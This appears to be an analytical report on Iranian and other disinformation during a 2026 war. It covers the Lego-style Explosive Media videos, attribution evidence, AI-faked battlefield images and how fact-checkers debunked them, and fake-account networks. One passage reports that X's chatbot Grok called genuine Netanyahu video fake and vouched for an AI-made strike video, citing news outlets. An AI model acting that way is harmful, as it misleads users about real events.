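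Mr Explosive discussed the group's funding again on 30 November, in an interview with the presenter Asieh Namdar on CGTN, China's state-run English-language broadcaster. According to *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), from the Persian-language site Gooya News, he repeated that the group is independent and that the government does not run it. He named music sales and licensing as sources of income, and claimed that a member of the US armed forces gives the group part of his monthly pay.

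Explosive Media does have songs to sell, and it also asks supporters for cryptocurrency, according to RRM Canada. The story that an American serviceman pays the makers is much harder to believe without a name or a payment record. It is also useful to them, since their videos depict that kind of American. The list of income in Gooya News also omits the customer he had admitted to in April. "The government does not run us" is a narrower denial than "no government", and it may well be true.

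Iranian officials have treated the group as an asset throughout. Embassies and a news site affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards shared its videos. On 2 December, two days after the CGTN interview, PressTV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) celebrated the group's inclusion in an annual list compiled by a research centre in Jordan. State media would probably praise a popular pro-government group whoever controlled it, so this publicity adds little evidence beyond the BBC admission.

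### Canada's attribution, step by step

RRM Canada's *Explosive Media* does not rely on the makers' honesty in arguing for a link to the state. It starts with the outlet's launch on Telegram and Instagram on 25 June 2025, a day after the ceasefire in the twelve-day war. The first videos were a minute long, in Persian, and drew few viewers.

On 7 March 2026 the outlet switched to English-language Lego videos. Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts, including the Russian broadcaster RT's, shared the first one within twelve hours. RRM Canada thinks this help mattered only at the beginning, because accounts in Russia and Iran produced about 4 million of the 83 million views it counted that month. Explosive Media then opened accounts on TikTok, Bluesky and several other platforms.

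To find out who was behind the outlet, the Canadian analysts examined its Persian videos, in which people show their faces. One man presents more than twenty of these videos, beginning with the earliest posts. The analysts judged that he probably works on production too.

A Lego video posted on Instagram on 17 March 2026 listed "M. Taha Ansari Mohseri" as a collaborator, and the analysts thought he strongly resembled the presenter. Instagram adds a collaborator only if that person accepts, so the makers could not have listed him without his agreement.

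The analysts then found that the same man had worked on Saeed Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential campaign and went on appearing in Jalili's official accounts after the election. Jalili, a hardliner and former nuclear negotiator who lost that election to Masoud Pezeshkian, represents the supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council. According to the Canadian analysts, the man appeared on Jalili's Telegram channel in June 2025 and told its followers to find him at Explosive Media. The analysts inferred that Jalili or his staff had probably agreed to this.

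That last step, the claim that Jalili's channel promoted Explosive Media, would be the strongest because it involves his own channel and not only a former helper's career, but it is also the worst documented. Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), the foreign ministry's edition of the same text, cites posts from 22 December 2024 and 15 January 2025 in its endnotes, months before the outlet opened. Either the analysts cited the wrong posts, or these posts show only that the man was still appearing in Jalili's accounts. They don't confirm that Jalili's channel ever promoted Explosive Media.

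RRM Canada also made smaller slips. Its text spells the man's surname "Mohseri", but the Instagram account in the illustration ends in "mohseni". A third account, which the analysts do not discuss, is also listed as a collaborator on the March video. Another illustration shows a post by the British channel GB News, which RRM Canada labels as an Explosive Media video. GB News captioned it "Iran state TV releases Lego animated propaganda video", which would better fit the Revayat-e Fath film. If the analysts confused the two, they credited Explosive Media with some of the work of an openly state-run producer.

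Even so, a presenter who has been with the outlet from the start, and who put his name to one of its Lego videos, very probably worked for Jalili in 2024. That is a personal tie to a powerful politician, but it isn't evidence that Jalili ordered, approved or paid for a video, since campaign workers often move on to media companies that share their politics. Mr Explosive's one word to the BBC is better evidence about payment than anything in the Canadian report.

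It is also unclear whether Jalili and the "customer" are connected. Masoud Pezeshkian, who heads the government, defeated Jalili in the 2024 election and belongs to a rival faction. A ministry could buy videos from a group whose members prefer Jalili, and Jalili's circle could help a group without any ministry being involved.

RRM Canada's summary also expresses confidence inconsistently. It calls the operation "directly linked" to the Iranian state, but two paragraphs later it calls Explosive Media "likely linked" to Jalili. The published evidence connects the operation to the state only through Jalili, so the link to the state cannot be more certain than the link to him. Canada may hold secret intelligence that would justify the firmer wording, but RRM Canada attributes its finding to open sources, so "likely linked" is the better description.

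In July, The Jerusalem Post called the outlet "IRGC-linked." This goes further than the Canadian finding, which doesn't mention the Revolutionary Guards. The newspaper's only support for the link was Loomer's accusation and the "customer" remark, and a government customer could be a body other than the Guards.

### The Lego cartoonist in America

In July 2026, *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026), from the Israeli news site mako, claimed in its title to reveal who was behind Iran's Lego propaganda videos. *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, presented their author as a nurse from the United States. Both articles relied on the New York Post.

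The man is Mahdi Hemmat, a 37-year-old Iranian-American who worked as a neonatal nurse in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, until 2025. He calls himself a "Lego journalist" and posts on his own accounts, which have nearly 160,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok. The text of mako's article calls him one of the makers, a more cautious claim than the one in its title.

Hemmat had also spoken publicly, giving RT an interview under his own name three months earlier. *Iran winning information war* (2026), torre.news' repost of the interview, introduces him as an Iranian-American Lego cartoonist. He told RT that "the Islamic Republic of Iran and its supporters" were mocking Trump with Lego animations. mako took this as an admission of responsibility, but the remark describes a whole genre and doesn't connect him to any particular studio.

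Hemmat is best regarded as a separate producer. He works openly in America from his own accounts, while Explosive Media says its team is in Tehran and its spokesman hides his face. Their subjects overlap somewhat, which probably added to the confusion. In July both published cartoons about Graham's death, and both used the idea of a target list. Hemmat also posted a video of Loomer with a sniper's crosshairs on her head, while Loomer attributed a video called "Bullseye Loomer" to Explosive Media. They may have copied or reposted each other, or Loomer may have credited the wrong account. Hemmat and Explosive Media may have been in contact, but similar cartoons about the same week's news are poor evidence of it.

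RRM Canada found a growing number of other imitators, and Fragho told the makers about a Greek group that uses the style to campaign against the American base at Souda Bay in Crete. The makers replied that they loved them all. Anyone with similar tools can now make a convincing "Iranian" Lego video, so investigators can no longer identify the producer from the style alone and have to start from the account that first posted the video.

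### YouTube's ban and Lego's silence

YouTube removed Explosive Media's channel in the spring, but accounts differ on when and why. Cline dates the removal to 12 April. That cannot have been the first removal, because Combs reported on 10 April that the channel was gone and quoted the group's complaint that YouTube had taken it down "again". A YouTube spokesman told AFP that the suspension dated from 27 March. Most likely, the group lost a channel in March, opened another and lost that too.

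The group said that YouTube had objected to "violent content", and asked whether Lego animations could really be violent. YouTube instead cited its rules on spam and deception, and did not elaborate. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, noted that those rules cover anything from misleading thumbnails to financial fraud. Hiding a tie to a government might count as deception, but YouTube did not accuse the group of that in its statement.

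The silence let Tehran give its own explanation. Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, wrote that YouTube had shut down an "independent" channel "to suppress the truth" about the war. At about the same time, Mr Explosive was telling the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer.

The ban did little to stop the videos, which other people kept sharing on YouTube itself. Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April and then restored it. In July, X removed the cartoon about Graham and locked the group's account. The group claimed that the cartoon had 1.9 million views by then. The cartoon stayed up on Telegram.

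The Lego Group, the Danish company whose toys the videos imitate, has said even less than YouTube. The National contacted the company repeatedly from April by email, through its website and on LinkedIn, and got no reply. A public relations firm that represents the company eventually wrote that there was "no comment from the Lego Group", as Combs reported in *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos* (2026).

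Lego had been more willing to talk about China's Lego-style COVID film in 2020, when it told Business Insider that it had no part in the animation and was focused on "bringing play to children and families". Lesser guessed that the Iran war is so divisive in America that the company fears offending customers on either side. His FDD colleague Max Meizlish wondered whether it was afraid of Iranian hackers.

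A lawsuit against anonymous animators in Tehran would be unlikely to succeed, but Lego could still ask platforms to remove videos that infringe its rights. YouTube's policy guide lists unauthorised use of other people's material as a breach, according to The National. Lego may have complained privately, though neither it nor YouTube has said so.

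## Fabricated battlefield images and how they were checked

Social media also filled with pictures of burning warships and ruined bases. Unlike the cartoons, these were mistaken for real footage. Fact-checkers usually showed within a few days that a picture was fake, but they had much less success finding out who had made it.

### The burning aircraft carrier

At the start of the war the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the USS Abraham Lincoln, an American aircraft carrier, with ballistic missiles. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, replied on 1 March that the missiles "didn't even come close". By then X users were sharing two videos of a carrier in flames. One post claiming that Iran had sunk the ship had 8 million views by midday on 2 March.

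*Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) compares the first clip with press photographs of the ship. The real deck has empty space on both sides of the painted runway lines, but the deck in the clip has space on only one side, and the ship's edge is too clean for a missile to have torn the rest away. Copies of the clip carried the name of an Instagram account, but that account had disappeared, so Tuquero could not trace the clip further. No sailors had reported a hit, though Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told Tuquero that those on the carrier and on nearby ships would have seen one.

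The second clip was easier to disprove. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, found that someone had posted it on 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war, with an Arabic caption about an American carrier in the Red Sea. Duke published this on 1 March, the day an X account reposted the clip and boasted that four missiles had been enough. He thought the footage probably came from Arma 3, a military video game, but could not confirm that.

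Other clips of burning carriers followed. Sharon (2026), in *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?*, traced one to an Instagram account that advertises AI commercials and short films. Its owner had posted the clip in August 2025, six months before the war, with a caption calling it "10000% ai generated". In September 2026, users presented another clip as a new Iranian attack in the Sea of Oman, but it had been online since at least 17 March, according to Payne (2026) in *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*.

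Yemen's Houthis set a precedent in 2024, when they falsely claimed to have hit the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower. CBS News' *Disinformation campaign uses fake footage to claim attack on USS Eisenhower* describes how doctored pictures followed, which pro-Chinese and pro-Russian accounts helped spread. The Houthis made the claim over a weekend, and a Navy spokesperson denied it to CBS the following Tuesday.

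These are the burning ships that Lesser mentioned to RFE/RL. In *Navy should hit back harder against Houthi online disinformation*, Lesser (2024) noted that one fake picture from a Houthi supporter had drawn 850,000 views on X. He also described an analyst who posted his findings four days after the Houthis publicised a supposed attack. Lesser wanted the Navy to do this work itself, and faster. In 2026 Central Command answered the Lincoln claim quickly, but the false post still reached millions.

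### The radar picture, step by step

The Tehran Times' picture of a wrecked American radar is the best-documented fake, because several teams examined it independently. On 28 February the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had completely destroyed an early-warning radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times relayed the announcement on X without a picture, according to Thompson (2026), in *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*. The newspaper also posted two satellite images on X, labelled as the radar before and after the strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views, and copies in several languages brought the total into the millions.

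The checkers started with the "before" image, which matches a genuine Google Earth picture dated 10 February 2025, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026). The match let them identify the location as the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain, rather than a site in Qatar.

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, compared the two images and noticed three vehicles parked in exactly the same spots in both, although the pictures were supposedly taken a year apart. Some buildings also change shape between the images. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, found structures at the top and bottom of the "after" image that are missing from the "before" one, which a missile strike would not explain.

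Finally, they checked the picture for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output. Google's detector found it, which is strong evidence that someone used Google's AI on at least part of the picture. Failing to find it would have been much weaker evidence against AI use, because other companies' tools don't add this watermark.

BBC Verify dates the picture's spread to 1 March. By 3 March, Summers could cite findings from BBC Verify and Misbar, another fact-checking organisation.

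The image is certainly fake, but that doesn't establish what Iran hit. Iran did strike the Manama base on the first day of the war, and genuine satellite pictures show damage there, including to a white dome that appears in the fake. The Tehran Times had therefore published a picture of invented damage to a base that had been hit, and placed the base in the wrong country. The fake also doesn't prove that the radar in Qatar was intact. Thompson, writing on 3 March, found no official or satellite confirmation of the Guards' claim. She was checking a second supposed picture of the radar, which shows one octagonal antenna where the real installation has three round ones.

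A recent satellite photograph would normally settle such a question, but Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of imaging satellites, lengthened its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Impostors took advantage of the shortage. DW found an X account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images. The account had posted a picture of a Qatari refinery in which the same plume of smoke had evidently been pasted repeatedly.

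### The rumour that Netanyahu was dead

On 9 March Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards, suggested that something had happened to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. It based this on circumstantial details and a claim by Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, who had said on Russian-backed media that Iran had bombed Netanyahu's hideout and killed his brother. According to The Jerusalem Post, Tasnim noted that nobody had confirmed or denied the speculation.

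Social media users then began citing other events as evidence that Netanyahu was dead. He missed a meeting on 11 March. The next day someone called the US Treasury secretary out of a television interview to see Trump, and a post that took this as proof of Netanyahu's death drew 8.3 million views. Other users posted fakes. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a video of a man like Netanyahu lying on rubble, in which two workers merge into each other and a third vanishes. Someone also fabricated a screenshot suggesting that the prime minister's office had lost contact with him. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though that count would also include posts rejecting the rumour.

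The main dispute soon became whether genuine video was fake. Netanyahu gave a press conference by video link on 12 March, and a still from it seemed to show six fingers on his right hand, a familiar flaw in AI images. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, checked the full recording the next day and found five. The light had probably made part of his palm look like a finger.

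On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café outside Jerusalem, in which he joked about rumours that he was dead and held up both hands. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) describes how Reuters checked it that day. Reuters matched the interior to file pictures of the café, then confirmed the date from photographs and videos of the visit that the café had posted. The second step mattered more because an old video would also have matched the interior.

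Later laboratory tests were weaker evidence than the café's own photographs, because detection software can misread compressed video. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the video. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported on 20 March that three expert teams that examined it for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM also found none. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed Netanyahu's videos, although they could read the year 2026 on the café's till, where sceptics had seen 2024.

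X's automated and volunteer checks made things worse. Its chatbot, Grok, told users that the press conference showed six fingers and then called the café video a deepfake. When Netanyahu posted an outdoor video on 16 March, a Community Note labeled that fake too, because a ring seemed to vanish from his finger. Chowdhury concludes that the internet "had already made up its mind". He shows that the doubters were vocal but doesn't measure how many people believed them.

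### False strikes on cities

BBC Verify gave as a typical example of an AI fake a video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. The video was easy to believe because Iran was firing at Israel. BBC Verify identified it as AI-generated by about the end of the war's first week, and found it in more than 300 posts, which users had shared tens of thousands of times. It did not name the first poster or explain how it determined that the video was fake. Many users asked Grok whether the video was real, and Grok often answered that it was. Grok cited Newsweek and Reuters in support, according to TechBriefly's *U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026).

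An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building, in flames drew tens of millions of views. Maram Susli, a commentator based in Australia who posts as "Syrian Girl", shared a still picture that supposedly also showed the tower burning. Summers ran a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, and reported on 3 March that it was a 2015 photograph of the tower in fog. Iranian attacks had damaged two other Dubai landmarks, the Burj Al Arab hotel and the Palm Jumeirah island, so people following the news had some reason to believe the picture showed a fire.

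### How many fakes there were

The figure commentators quote most often comes from the New York Times. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, Thompson and Cardia (2026) reported that the newspaper had identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, on platforms including X, TikTok and Facebook. They counted unique fakes, so a video that appeared in 300 posts would add only one. The figure is a minimum, because reporters cannot find everything, and it can't show what share of all false war images were made with AI, because they did not draw a random sample.

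Thompson and Cardia gave 110 as a total for AI fakes about the war, covering "every aspect of the fighting". Siskind and Chernin's brief for FDD and The Cipher Brief's April opinion article, *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, overstate the finding by describing all 110 as deepfakes with a pro-Iran message. The Decoder attributes the finding that most of the fakes favoured Iran to Cyabra, a social media analysis firm that made a separate estimate of 145 million views.

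Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) used a different measure, the number of Community Notes on X that mentioned AI. More than 5,000 had done so since the war began, a record. They made up 7% to 8% of all notes on X, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. These percentages cover every subject, not only the war, and a note that mentions AI may be wrong. The search terms were also broad and included "palm", the name of an old Google model, which could match notes about Dubai's Palm Jumeirah or the palm of Netanyahu's hand. The rise is probably real, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

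### Who made them

Siskind and Chernin claimed on 19 March that "the majority of these videos are produced by Iranian government-linked influence networks". They did not break the videos down by who made them. The Times count they cited covers what the fakes show, and fakes that make Iran look good could come from outside Iran.

Iranian state bodies published some of the fabricated images. Besides the radar picture and the bloodied backpack from the embassy in Austria, the Tehran Times' account posted an AI video of a burning skyscraper in Bahrain on 2 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s AI disinformation campaign*. State material also reached the foreign press indirectly. Der Spiegel and other German news organisations had received photographs from an agency called SalamPix, and Der Spiegel removed several that were very likely AI-generated. An Iranian photographer admitted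 passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without disclosing their source.

There is no sign that the Iranian government made the carrier videos, though Iranian accounts may have spread them. One began as an AI creator's advertisement for his own skills, and another was probably game footage from the previous war.

People posted some of the other fakes for money. X pays users whose posts attract a large audience. Nikita Bier, its head of product, said the company had caught a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. He had renamed them "Iran War Monitor", or something similar, the day before the war began. X had also found accounts run from Pakistan that were called "IDF Girl", after the initials of Israel's military. NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos* quotes Bier as writing that the people behind such accounts cared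 only about "what gets impressions, not the political leaning".

Bier put the share of such posters at 99%, but he published no data either. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 for every million views by verified users. At that rate, the post about the sunken Lincoln would have earned less than $100 for its first 8 million views, even if every viewer had been verified. That is little money for one post, but it might be worthwhile for someone running 31 accounts.

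On 3 March X announced that it would suspend users from its payment scheme for 90 days if they posted AI war videos without a label. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" afterwards. This could mean that many posters had motives other than money, or that X was slow to enforce its rule. X did not tell AFP how many accounts it had suspended.

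Some accounts cannot be clearly tied to either the state outlets or the profiteers. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* (2026) describes a group of TikTok accounts that gained 25 million views within days. Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, suspected a link to Iran because of the timing, but said the accounts lacked the data for a definite attribution. Alimardani of Witness told Tuquero that people who use AI to spread Tehran's story could be sincere sympathisers or paid contractors. Siskind and Chernin may have been right about some of these accounts, but they had no published basis for saying "the majority".

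### True pictures that people called fake

The backpack picture harmed the cause it was meant to serve. The strike on the Minab school was real, but Alimardani said that exposing such fakes gave an argument to people who denied it. Some users also dismissed a real photograph of the victims' burial site as fake. Liars benefit when known fakes make people doubt true evidence, an effect called the liar's dividend.

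Some of the deniers offered evidence that only looked scientific. The Cipher Brief uses the journalist Craig Silverman's term for this, "forensic cosplay". In one case, users circulated coloured heatmaps that supposedly proved press photographs of a strike site in eastern Tehran were AI-generated. Forensic experts found the maps meaningless, but the thread sharing them reached hundreds of thousands of views before any correction.

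In another case, a fake research institute applied error level analysis to a New York Times photograph. This technique looks for edited areas by comparing compression levels across an image file. The institute ran the test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, which is a new file with its own compression, so the test could reveal nothing about the original. The false result still drew more than 600,000 views.

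The Cipher Brief presents these cases as an innovation in Iran's campaign, but that is hard to accept for the photographs from eastern Tehran. Iran wanted the world to see what American and Israeli bombs had done, and defenders of the bombing had more to gain from calling the pictures fake. The article does not identify who made the heatmaps.

Trump used the existence of fakes similarly. He called AI Iran's "disinformation weapon" and, without evidence, accused Western media of working closely with Tehran. Brendan Carr, who chairs the US broadcasting regulator, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war.

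### Fakes on the American and Israeli side

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted a clip from the video game War Thunder as if it were real combat and added "Bye bye". He deleted it after a Community Note identified the game. There is no sign that he knew the clip came from a game, so this was a mistake rather than disinformation.

Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video of him urging Iranians in Persian to take to the streets and "finish the job" of overthrowing their government. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. This is less serious than an invented air strike because the message was presumably his own, but the video made him appear to speak Persian, which he doesn't.

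The clearest Israeli parallel dates from June 2025, when an AI-assisted network closely timed its posts to Israel's air strikes on Evin Prison in Tehran and called for an uprising. Fittarelli and colleagues attributed the network to an Israeli agency or contractor. Its material included an AI-made video of the attack, which, like the radar picture, was a fabricated image of a real strike.

In *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026), the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh also found manipulated or AI-made content that showed Revolutionary Guards fleeing with their families and officials trying to escape. This content served Iran's enemies, but that does not show who made it, just as a fabricated image of a burning carrier does not prove that Tehran was responsible.

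## Covert accounts disclosed by platforms and investigators

Between March and October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and researchers at Clemson University exposed several Iranian networks of false accounts. Some predated the war, and most had attracted few real users. Investigators can seldom tell from a fabricated picture who ordered it, but they have more evidence to work with when they trace a false account, because platforms record much of where its operator logs in, when they post and which accounts they interact with.

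### The network Meta removed before the war

In a May interview about the war, Lesser told RFE/RL, citing Meta, that Iranian operatives had posed as Americans on Facebook and Instagram. That operation predated the war. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) came out on 11 March, eleven days after the first strikes, but its chapter on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, covers only networks Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. The report's title makes it easy to mistake the operation for a wartime one, as does Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a summary page that describes the report as covering "the first part of 2026" and gives the correct dates only further down.

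The network had 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages. Its operators started on X in 2024, with dozens of accounts that posed as American residents and shared one another's posts, and moved to Meta's platforms in the summer of 2025. Most of the accounts addressed Americans and other English speakers, though a smaller, earlier group wrote in Arabic for Iraqis.

A core of accounts that Meta calls "creators" produced the posts. The operators gave them fictitious careers and life stories. One claimed to be an American political scientist with a doctorate, another a women's rights activist, and another an Albanian satirical cartoonist. The operators also invented a media brand, Insighted 360. A larger group of cruder accounts, the "amplifiers", liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular.

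The operators used AI to generate faces for their fake accounts. A stolen portrait can expose a fake account because anyone can search for earlier copies of it, but an AI generator can produce several pictures of a person who doesn't exist. The operators also used clean devices, with no history of earlier fake accounts, and proxy servers, which make internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Meta's analysts still found the network through shared infrastructure, patterns of behaviour, and links to Iranian operations that Meta already knew about, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026).

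To find an audience, the creators reposted content from well-known pro-Palestinian users, added captions and tagged the original posters, probably in the hope that a real influencer would repost them in return. Few real users responded. About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, or roughly 140 per account, and the two Pages had about 15 followers. Meta says it caught the network before it could build a genuine audience. That may be true, but the operators had been on Instagram for months and on X for more than a year, and Meta benefits from describing its removals as early.

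David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters in March that the company had not yet seen significant new campaigns tied to the war. He said such operations "don't usually appear overnight" because operators need time to change their message and build accounts. His statement covers less than two weeks of fighting, so it shows little about the months that followed. Some operators also didn't need time to prepare, because their accounts were already in place.

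### Scottish and Irish profiles that switched to the war

On the day Meta published its report, Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, disclosed at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky that they linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Some posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile. Others posted in English and claimed to be Scottish, English or Irish.

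Before the war these accounts mostly discussed local grievances. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026), a June Euronews article on the same network, describes "Scottish" accounts that posted photographs of landscapes, supported independence and attacked the royal family. Scottish and Irish people talked to the accounts posing as their compatriots. Some of the Spanish-language accounts condemned the American immigration agency ICE after one of its officers shot Renée Good in Minneapolis.

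When the war began, the accounts switched to footage of Iranian strikes, praise for the dead supreme leader and posts about Iranian children killed in the bombing. Some shared AI-generated pictures of wrecked American bases. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien write in one place that the operators spent months building up followers and in another that they spent years. "Months" fits most of the accounts better, since Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* reports that most were less than a year old.

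The switch doesn't contradict Meta's statement, because the accounts weren't new and only nine of them seem to have been on Instagram. But it does show the limits of Agranovich's reasoning, because an operator who has already spent months building a believable Scottish nationalist persona can change what it posts about in an afternoon.

AI contributed little here. It generated the images of ruined bases and some of the profile pictures, while other profile pictures were stolen. Darren Linvill, the study's co-author, told PolitiFact that the people behind such campaigns create accounts "by hand" and work them into particular online communities. This manual work is slow, and it led to mistakes. One supposedly British account copied a post from another and put a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, which suggests its operator was switching between keyboards.

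Ella Murray, the study's lead author, told Euronews that the accounts were easier to connect because they posted the same war footage and hashtags. The Jerusalem Post reports that the accounts posing as Latina women posted nearly the same amount at nearly the same times, all through X's website. Metadata, the technical information attached to an account or post, connected eight of the nine Instagram accounts to Iran.

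The matching habits are good evidence that the accounts belonged together, and the metadata and the stray character point to Iran. These clues alone don't identify the Revolutionary Guards specifically, but they do suggest official help, because anyone posting from inside Iran in early March probably needed an exemption from the internet shutdown.

The Clemson Media Forensics Hub, where Murray and Linvill work, had described the same tactic earlier in a group of fake British accounts on X that supported the Scottish National Party and denounced Israel's conduct in Gaza. It attributed that network to the Guards or someone acting for them. By 2026 the method had spread to Instagram and Bluesky, but the operators lost much of their cover when they switched to the war, because an account posing as a Scottish nationalist stands out when it suddenly posts only about Iranian missiles.

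### Meta's August report

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers action the company took in the first half of the year, which included the heaviest fighting. It describes three more networks from Iran and a much larger one from Israel that also targeted Iranians. The table lists them with the two Iranian networks from the March report.

| Run from | Aimed at | Report | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Instagram followers |
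|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | United States, earlier Iraq | March | 8 | 2 | 294 | 41,000 |
| Iran and Germany | Azerbaijan | March | 367 | 3 | 360 | 34,000 |
| Iran | United States | August | 4 | none | 31 | 79,400 |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Sudan | August | 23 | 13 | 11 | 4,200 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan, with some activity in Georgia and Armenia | August | 15 | 7 | 96 | 77,200 |
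| Israel | Eight countries, including Iran and the United States | August | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 248,000 |

The American network in the August report had far fewer accounts than the one Meta removed before the war but nearly twice as many followers, about 2,600 per Instagram account. The format probably explains much of the difference. The earlier operators posted opinions as invented intellectuals, while the later ones ran political meme pages, which people follow without caring who is behind them.

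The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Their posts attacked Republicans and discussed immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and they made some of the material with AI. They tagged real journalists and politicians, and sent direct messages to prominent political figures and news outlets proposing joint posts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. A joint post could have put Iranian material in front of a politician's own followers, but nobody accepted.

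A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the network's engagement was "meaningful but limited", and the company estimated its reach as "moderate". That is a higher assessment than Meta gave the pre-war network, and it is the best evidence in either report that a covert Iranian operation found Americans who wanted its posts. But they followed it for jokes about American politics, and Meta doesn't list the war among the network's subjects. The approach resembles the anti-Trump appeal that Lesser saw in the Lego cartoons, though people can like a joke about Republicans without holding any particular view of Iran.

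These operators connected only through proxy servers and hosting companies in the United States and Canada. Meta says it found them through an internal investigation but doesn't say which traces led to Iran, which is reasonable because the operators can read the report too. Without those details, outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust, although Meta publishes technical indicators that other investigators can use to search for the same networks elsewhere.

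The Azerbaijani network in the August report had almost as many Instagram followers as the American one, although Azerbaijan has only about ten million people. Its operators ran what looked like local news outlets, each devoted to a single subject, such as religion or criticism of the European Union. They avoided openly praising Iran. They used AI to make pictures and videos in which invented characters criticised Azerbaijan's domestic policies. They also used separate staff and devices for each outlet and kept spare accounts, to make it harder for Meta to remove everything at once.

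The network aimed at Azerbaijan in the March report had been active since 2022. Some of its accounts posed as Azerbaijanis living in Moscow, and its operators commented under posts by established news organisations, including the BBC. Meta traced both networks to Azerbaijanis in Iran, and the older one also to Azerbaijanis in Germany, but it didn't say whether the same people were involved.

The African network was small, with about 12,800 accounts following its Facebook Pages and a few thousand following it on Instagram. Its operators posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates, and argued that African governments should not establish normal relations with Israel. They used AI to make polished graphics and posted them in local activists' Facebook groups. Iran was therefore using covert accounts to reach several audiences besides Americans, and for regional aims that had little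 to do with Trump.

### The network from Israel

The Israel-based network had more accounts and more Instagram followers than the three Iranian networks in the August report combined. Meta concluded that it was a commercial operation, probably working for several clients. It had pages posing as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Iranians saw messages against their government, while people in France, Britain and Australia saw campaigns against immigrants and Muslims.

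AI did more here than in any of the Iranian networks that Meta described. The operators connected an AI service to groups of automated accounts to generate and post comments suited to each post. The comments made the main accounts look popular so that more real users would see them. The operators called this setup "Mother-Child". It resembles the creators and amplifiers in the pre-war Iranian network, except that software did the amplifiers' work.

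Meta didn't name the clients or say how many of the followers were Iranian, so its report doesn't support attributing the messages to Israel's government. There is stronger evidence of an official Israeli role in the fake X accounts that Fittarelli and colleagues investigated in 2025. Linvill's team at Clemson had first noticed 37 of those accounts because they posted during the same hours and through X's website. The "Latina" accounts that Clemson later linked to the Revolutionary Guards posted in much the same way. This may be because both groups of operators worked set hours at a desk, whereas ordinary users post from their phones at all times of day.

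### OpenAI's seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, exposed an Iranian operation that reached readers through other people's publications. OpenAI called it "Bogus Bylines". People in Iran used ChatGPT to improve long articles and the messages offering them to editors. The articles then appeared under the names of seven fake Western journalists, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists*.

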